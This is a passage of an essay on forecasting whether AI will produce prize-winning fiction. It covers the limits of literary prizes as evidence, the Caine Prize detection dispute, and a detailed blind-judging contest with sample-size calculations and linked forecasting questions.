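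Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a system could write a prize-winning novel. The chance of a win with the AI's role disclosed might be 0.6% if the system has the ability and 0.1% if it doesn't, since a person might do most of the work. A win would then be six times as likely with the ability as without it, and would raise the forecaster's estimate to 86%. If experts instead judged the system's novels blind, it might pass 80% of the time with the ability and 10% without. A pass would be eight times as likely with the ability, so it would be only slightly stronger evidence than a win. But the value of information is 0.40 bits for the blind test, nearly 280 times the 0.0014 bits for the prize, because the prize will almost certainly go to someone else and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from that.

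### One winner a year

Most big prizes have one winner a year, so forecasts about them are hard to check. If the chance of an AI win is 0.5% a year, the chance of no AI win in ten years is about 95%. If it is 5% a year, the chance of no win in ten years is still about 60%. A forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten would probably never find out. The jury also usually changes from year to year, so ten years of results aren't ten trials of the same thing.

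A single dispute can decide a question about a prize with only one winner, because an error about that winner reverses the answer. The same error about one book in a sample of 14,419 would hardly matter. In October 2026 *The Atlantic* reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story with which Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, as AI-generated. *The Atlantic* told NPR, for *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), that Pangram had classified the 25 previous winning stories as entirely human-written. Kundizeza denied using AI, and the award stands. According to a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, an investigator examined the metadata of his drafts, which covered up to 27 hours of work, and the review found no evidence of generative AI.

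The rules also change, and a change can affect any step in the chain. From 2027 the Caine Prize will require publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any AI use, which should make disclosure more likely. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that AlphaPolis changed its guidelines to ban AI-generated works after the tidying novel won, then cancelled the printed book and the manga.

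In October 2026, three French entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction in French co-written with AI. According to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026), it did not yet have a jury or declared prize money. If it is ever awarded, a book written with AI will win however good or bad the entries are, and a careless forecaster could mistake that win for a breakthrough in AI's ability.

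### The case for prizes

Prestige milestones still have several advantages. Jurors don't work for the company whose system wrote the book, whereas AI companies often choose which test results to publish. A Booker winner has to beat the best novels that publishers can find, while the human writers in most blind experiments were amateurs, or professionals working quickly for a small fee. Prizes are also hard to train for, because developers can't train a model on next year's jury. Most people know roughly what winning the Booker means, while few could explain an odds ratio of 1.87.

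The strongest reason to treat a prize as evidence of ability is that the jury is independent. Its verdict is good evidence of a book's quality if the organisers admit machine-written work and the jurors don't know who wrote what. It is good evidence of the system's ability only if someone also records how many drafts the system wrote and what people changed.

If a model's unedited novel won a major prize at the first attempt, that would be very impressive, but we would learn little from a loss, because nearly all novels lose. Prizes are also fairly hard to train for. Developers could train on past winners, much as researchers trained models on the complete works of thirty authors, but past winners reflect the taste of earlier juries.

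The public's understanding of a prize doesn't help much, because people know what the prize is but not the steps that lead to it. Few people who saw the headlines about Qudan's novel will have heard that AI wrote about a page of it.

The last argument is that recognition matters in itself, and nothing above weakens it. The Caine Prize is worth $13,000, and Kundizeza told NPR that even the shortlist brings "a lot of recognition and publicity". Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, objects to a prize that celebrates machine-made novels. On her view, the prize exists to reward a person, so a jury can turn down an excellent machine-written book without misjudging its quality.

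Prizes are therefore the right target for questions about acceptance, such as whether the literary world will honour a book it knows a machine wrote. Disclosure and eligibility make it harder to judge ability from a prize, but they are part of what a forecaster of acceptance wants to know. Likewise, a record company that wants to know whether generated songs will push its artists down the charts should forecast chart places.

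Prizes and bestseller lists are a poor guide to most writers' incomes. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sales in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Even among books with no AI text, revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. The fall was worse where AI books were more common, though the data can't prove that AI caused it. No prize or famous bestseller marked the change, so a forecaster waiting for one would have missed it.

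## Turning a creative milestone into a question that can be settled

Two people could read every novel published before 2030 and still disagree about whether the prediction "AI will write a Pulitzer-caliber novel by 2030" had come true. The prediction fails Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the future would have to ask what it meant.

The clairvoyant would need more detail before answering. Does "by 2030" include 2030 itself? Does a novel count if a person planned the plot, or picked the book out of a hundred drafts? Who decides that it is of Pulitzer caliber, and is one enthusiastic critic enough? Metaculus gives the example of whether one country will be at war with another. Even someone who could see the future couldn't settle that without a definition of "at war", because countries now usually fight without declaring war.

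When nobody clears up such points beforehand, a forecaster can defend a prediction against almost any outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard defences: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. It also notes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. An enthusiast who predicted a Pulitzer-caliber novel by 2030 could use either defence if none appeared, and a sceptic could dismiss a very good novel as not quite good enough.

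### Exact questions and important ones

An exact question is easy to write if you don't care what it is about. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a tournament can only score forecasts of things like Spanish bond yields, and any one of those is weak evidence about the eurozone. We could ask whether a novel that names a language model on its copyright page will appear on a certain bestseller list on a certain date. Anyone could check the answer, but it wouldn't help us much in judging how well machines write.

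An exact question can also miss what it was meant to ask. *Systematizing Epistemics* considers a question about whether Democrats will pass a bill, identified by its number, with 51 votes in the Senate. If Congress folded the bill into a larger one and passed that, the answer would be No, although the Democrats had got what they wanted. Conversely, the answer can be Yes when the intended event hasn't happened. *Best practices for question writing* adapts a real tournament question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives. The question was meant to be about conflict, but a warship running over a fishing boat by accident would have counted.

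The same guide warns about "trivial pathways", where the answer depends on something other than what the forecaster cares about. Its example is the question of when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. The yearly competition attracts little interest, so the date depends mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill works on it. A question about a Pulitzer-caliber novel has the same weakness, since the companies with the best models may have no interest in fiction.

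### How often questions fail

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without scoring anyone's forecast. It resolves the question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. A question about whether an AI-written story would win the 2026 Caine Prize might have ended as Ambiguous, given the dispute over the winner. If the prize had closed down, Metaculus might have annulled the question.

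About 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system uses AI agents to write questions and other agents to reject bad ones. It kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts, all about events in late 2025. An expert resolved a random 100 by hand and found that three needed annulling, which gives an estimated rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%).

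If machine-written questions failed 8% of the time, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer failures only about one time in 27, so they probably do fail less often than that. But they ran for under three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years and so have more time for an assumption to fail. The twelve topics they covered did not include the arts. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

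All three failures came from missing data. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the source named in the question didn't publish the figures. The automatic resolver caught only one of the three. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions (0.3%), so a low annulment rate can mean that the resolver misses questions it should annul.

People who bet on a vague claim have to clarify it later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter to settle it. A question about whether a machine's writing is "Pulitzer-caliber" would depend on a much vaguer term than "restaurant".

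### From a slogan to a contest

The word "caliber" suggests the claim is about quality, so the example question should be about ability. Disclosed publication and recognition need separate questions. A second draft might read: "Before January 1, 2030, an AI system will be able to write novels as good as those that win the Pulitzer Prize."

The question can be settled only if someone has the system write novels and gets people to read them, which requires a contest with an organiser and a funder.

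The organiser should test one system, named in advance. If five systems entered and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The organiser should also limit the budget, because a system with more money can write and discard more drafts. A limit of $1,000 a novel would be generous at current prices and still far below a professional writer's fee.

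Human help should be limited to one short prompt that is the same for every novel and contains no plot or characters. Nobody may edit the text or choose among the results, because a person with good taste can make a weak model look strong, as the Slovak poetry prize showed. The system itself may write twenty drafts and keep one, because judging one's own drafts is part of writing.

The comparison novels are harder to choose. The system mustn't have trained on them, and developers don't always say exactly when their training data ends, so the simplest solution is to make the system finish writing before the human novels come out. There also have to be enough novels, and the Pulitzer jury names only a few finalists a year. The longlists of the Booker Prize and the National Book Award are better because together they contain about twenty. Some longlisted novels may contain AI text by then, so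 the novelists should have to declare that theirs don't.

This changes the claim, because a longlisted novel is good but not necessarily of Pulitzer caliber. Metaculus' rule on headlines therefore requires removing the word "Pulitzer".

The judges should have experience of fiction, as in consensual assessment, because general readers already tend to prefer machine prose and their preference would be weak evidence of literary quality. The judges also need to be unfamiliar with the books, which will be difficult for novels on famous longlists. Any judge who recognises a book will have to be replaced.

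### How many judges?

Suppose each judge reads one machine novel and one human novel and picks the better. If the machine is no better or worse, it wins 50% of the time. To tell a true preference of 60% from 50%, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent judgements required is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

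The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two preferences, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

Ten judges who each compare twenty pairs would produce 200 judgements, which looks like enough. But the judgements aren't independent, because a judge who dislikes one machine novel will probably dislike the next. If two judgements by the same person correlate at r, then k judges giving m judgements each are worth only

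km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, that is 200/2.9, or about 69. More reading by the same ten people can't fix this, since the formula never rises above k/r, which is 100 here.

At the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts, reading a 100,000-word novel costs about $830, so we can compare the options by price:

| Judges | Pairs each | Total judgements | Worth in independent judgements | Cost of reading |
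|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 69 | $333,000 |
| 29 | 20 | 580 | 200 | $967,000 |
| 55 | 5 | 275 | 196 | $458,000 |
| 194 | 1 | 194 | 194 | $323,000 |

Recruiting many people to compare one pair each is cheapest, though finding 194 qualified judges would take a lot of work.

The same problem arises with the novels. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts' agreement about quality was 0.41. If that is roughly the correlation between two experts judging the same pair, 200 judges sharing ten pairs of novels would provide only about as much information as 23 independent judgements. A machine can avoid this by writing 200 novels, one for each judge, which a human novelist couldn't do. The human novels can be reused as long as the claim is about those particular novels, not literary fiction in general.

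### Testing for parity

A test for a difference is the wrong tool for showing that a machine is as good as a human. With only twenty judgements, any result from 6 to 14 wins would count as "no significant difference", so someone could claim parity just by running a small test. The experiment with the Beethoven imitation did something similar, perhaps unintentionally.

The alternative is to decide beforehand how large a shortfall would matter, and then require the evidence to rule it out. Suppose we would accept a machine that experts choose more than 40% of the time. The test then has to reject the possibility that the true share is 40% or less. If the true share is 50%, an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test requires

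n = (1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 151

A margin of five points instead of ten would require more than 600 judgements. The ten-point margin is partly a way to save money, and readers could reasonably object that 40% isn't parity. But 40% is still demanding by past results, since experts chose prompted models' short excerpts only 27% of the time in 2025.

With 200 judges, a system passes if it wins at least 92 comparisons. A system whose true share of wins was 40% would pass just under 5% of the time, one at 45% about 42% of the time, and one at true parity almost 90% of the time. The contest therefore can't reliably identify a system that is slightly worse than the human novelists.

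### The final wording

*Will expert readers, judging blind, choose an AI system's novels over prize-longlisted novels at least 92 times out of 200?*

1. Before October 1, 2029, the organisers name one AI system, whose developer may not change it afterwards.
2. Before January 1, 2030, the system writes 200 novels in English, each between 60,000 and 150,000 words long. Every novel starts from the same published prompt of at most 200 words, which may set the length and language but no plot, characters or style. Computing may cost up to $1,000 a novel, in 2026 dollars.
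3. The system may discard its own drafts. No person may edit, reject or choose a novel, and all 200 enter the contest.
4. The comparison novels are all those of at least 50,000 words that first appear in 2030, are on that year's longlist for the Booker Prize or the National Book Award for Fiction, and have authors who declare that AI wrote none of the text.
5. The judges are 200 people who since 2020 have published a novel with a publisher that pays its authors, reviewed fiction for a newspaper or magazine, or taught literature or creative writing at a university. None may have a financial tie to an AI developer.
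6. Each judge receives one machine novel and one comparison novel, drawn by lot, in random order and identical plain type, without titles or authors' names. The judge chooses the better novel, and may give up on either after 100 pages. The organisers replace any judge who recognises a book.
7. The answer is Yes if the judges choose the machine's novel 92 times or more, and No if they choose it less often. If only 150 to 199 judges have finished by December 31, 2031, the threshold becomes the smallest number of wins that a system with a true share of 40% would reach less than 5% of the time.
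8. A university or charity runs the contest and must hold $750,000 for it by July 1, 2029, none of it from an AI developer. Three arbiters, named by the same date, decide anything these rules leave open, and do so before they see the results.
9. The question is annulled if the money isn't there, if fewer than ten comparison novels qualify, or if fewer than 150 judges finish.

The clairvoyant would now only need to look up a number. Arbiters settle unclear cases, such as whether an online magazine counts as a magazine. The question also suits a site like Metaculus, because anyone can look up the result of the two-year contest in a minute.

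If nobody pays, the question is annulled, because resolving it No would make it partly a forecast about fundraising, which is the Angry Birds problem again. But forecasters may then spend three years on a question that is never scored. A separate question about whether the money will be in place would at least show them how likely annulment is.

### Money, style and pleasing the judges

Reading would cost about $333,000 and computing up to $200,000, which leaves about $217,000 for recruitment, printing and the arbiters. The total is a lot for a single forecasting question, but it would be easier to justify if a publisher or a writing school had a decision that depended on the answer. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, thinks that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a specific decision, and complains that few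 AI forecasts are commissioned this way.

Judges may also recognise a machine's style. Suppose one judge in five spots the machine's novel and votes against it on principle, while the rest split evenly. The machine then wins 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, of the comparisons, and a system at true parity fails the contest 95% of the time. The organisers can ask judges afterwards which novel they thought was the machine's, but a judge who disliked a novel may call it machine-made for that reason. Rewriting everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals, won't work here, because style is part of what the judges are assessing. I would leave this bias uncorrected and publish the judges' guesses beside the result.

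Paid judges might have a chatbot read the books for them. Model judges can strongly favour machine prose, so even a few paid judges who did this could skew the count. A ten-minute phone call with each judge about each novel would catch most of them.

Finally, developers can train models to please this kind of judge. They can't train against the comparison novels, which don't exist when the system writes, but they could pay hundreds of novelists and critics for their preferences and train on those. This is a problem only if the resulting novels make a better first impression without being better, which the contest wouldn't reveal. As a check that doesn't affect the official answer, the organisers could ask the judges again six months later which novel they would recommend to a friend.

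### Linked questions

A result on ability would leave most of the original slogan's readers unsatisfied, since many of them want to know whether such a book will appear and win something. Tetlock suggests covering a big issue with a cluster of small questions that can each be settled. For whether China is becoming more aggressive, his cluster includes clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights and defence spending. Here is a cluster for the novel, with the same closing date of December 31, 2031 for each question:

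| Question | What a forecaster could infer from a Yes | What a forecaster could infer from a No |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: does the system win 92 of the 200 comparisons? | It writes novels that experts like about as much as longlisted ones | It is probably worse, or the judges spotted its style |
| Disclosed publication: does a publisher that has had a Pulitzer fiction finalist since 2015 release a novel and state by publication day that AI wrote more than half the words? | A leading publisher thinks that such a book is worth the criticism | Little about ability; publishers may be wary or authors silent |
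| Eligibility: do the rules of the Pulitzer, the Booker or the National Book Award let such a novel compete? | A win is at least possible | A win is impossible, however good the novel |
| Recognition: does one of those three prizes go to such a novel, with the disclosure made before the jury decides? | A jury will honour a book that it knows a machine mostly wrote | Almost nothing about ability |

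The answers are more informative together than separately. If the system passes the contest but no publisher releases such a novel, the obstacle is the market rather than the prose. If a disclosed novel wins a prize even though the system failed the contest, the people who worked on that novel probably contributed a lot, or the jury was rewarding the idea. A forecaster can also check the probabilities against each other. A novel must be published and eligible before it can win recognition, so the chance of recognition can't exceed the chance of publication or the chance of eligibility.

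The ability question is the only one where either result should change beliefs substantially. A system at true parity is about 18 times as likely to pass as one whose true share is 40%, and the weaker system is about eight times as likely to fail. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should be about 95% confident of parity after a pass and 11% after a failure.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist in Tetlock's audience, doubted that small events add up, since a country may have its own reasons for each clash. Tetlock agreed that they don't have to, and claimed only that the answers should tip a debate one way or the other. In his most ambitious version, two opposing camps each write ten or twenty questions that they expect to answer better than the other side. A camp wins by doing better on its opponents' questions as well as its own. He admits that famous pundits have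 little reason to take part, because their admirers already expect them to win.

Sempere notes that a cluster of very similar questions takes more work to write and can be dull to forecast. He still thinks an index of several overlapping questions captures a vague idea better than any one of them, and mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper about forecasting catastrophes, also recommends a portfolio of questions, because the most relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

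One can choose which questions to include by asking people what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly shift the interviewees' views about the risks of AI. Someone could do the same with ten novelists and ten AI researchers for a small fraction of the contest's price.

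### Panels, yearly scores and a classroom

A standing panel of experts is a cheaper way to settle vague questions. Its members could say each December whether any AI system can write a Pulitzer-caliber novel, and forecasters would predict their verdict. A panel can also judge what nobody has tried, such as what a laboratory could do if it made fiction a priority. Tetlock describes a similar idea from Drazen Prelec of MIT, in which forecasters predict whether a panel of Russia specialists will conclude that Russia has become more aggressive, without anyone defining "aggressive".

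The question still needs careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described three speeds of AI progress up to 2030, the fastest of which included AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

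Two respondents could both answer 25% and mean different things. One might see a 25% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognise it. Another might be certain that progress will be borderline and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal says he thinks many respondents misread the long question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stand. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored.

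A panel's members would also have to read the novels, or their verdict would rest on reputation. I would rather use a panel the way the contest uses its arbiters, to settle unusual cases that no rule covers. The named judge in Alexander's bet about pictures had that kind of job, but the judges in Marcus and Brundage's bet have to decide what "caliber" means.

Repeating the contest every year and reporting the score would remove the arbitrary line between 91 wins and 92. Forecasters would predict the machine's share of the choices and could learn from each year's result. With 200 judgements, the margin of error on one year's score is about seven points either way, and the standard error of the change between two years is five points. A rise from 35% to 40% would therefore mean little, but a rise from 30% to 50% over four years would be hard to explain by chance. The human novels would change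 every year, so a weak longlist would make the machine look better. The larger difficulty is the cost, which would be half a million dollars or more each time.

In *Propel AI hands-on session* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford built a simple exercise around a vague claim. Small groups considered the claim that by 2028 "at least one novel on the New York Times bestseller list" would be one "written by an AI". The handout had space for each group to revise the claim, give evidence, and enter a score from 0 for No to 100 for Yes. Potts planned to store the answers so that someone could check them later.

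Most of the evidence was about ability, such as growth in the amount of text a model can process at once, from about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in 2019 to 10 million in 2025, but the claim was about sales and credit. One item did concern credit, a 2023 book of poems that Amazon lists with the model code-davinci-002 as author and three people as editors. A group that noticed this might have added that the novel must name the AI as its author, and then lowered its score.

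The exercise doesn't work as a survey, because scores from groups that have rewritten the claim differently can't be compared, but it is a very good first step in writing a question. If one group takes "by 2028" to include 2028 and another doesn't, or if only one allows a human editor, the question writer knows which terms to define before anyone makes a forecast.
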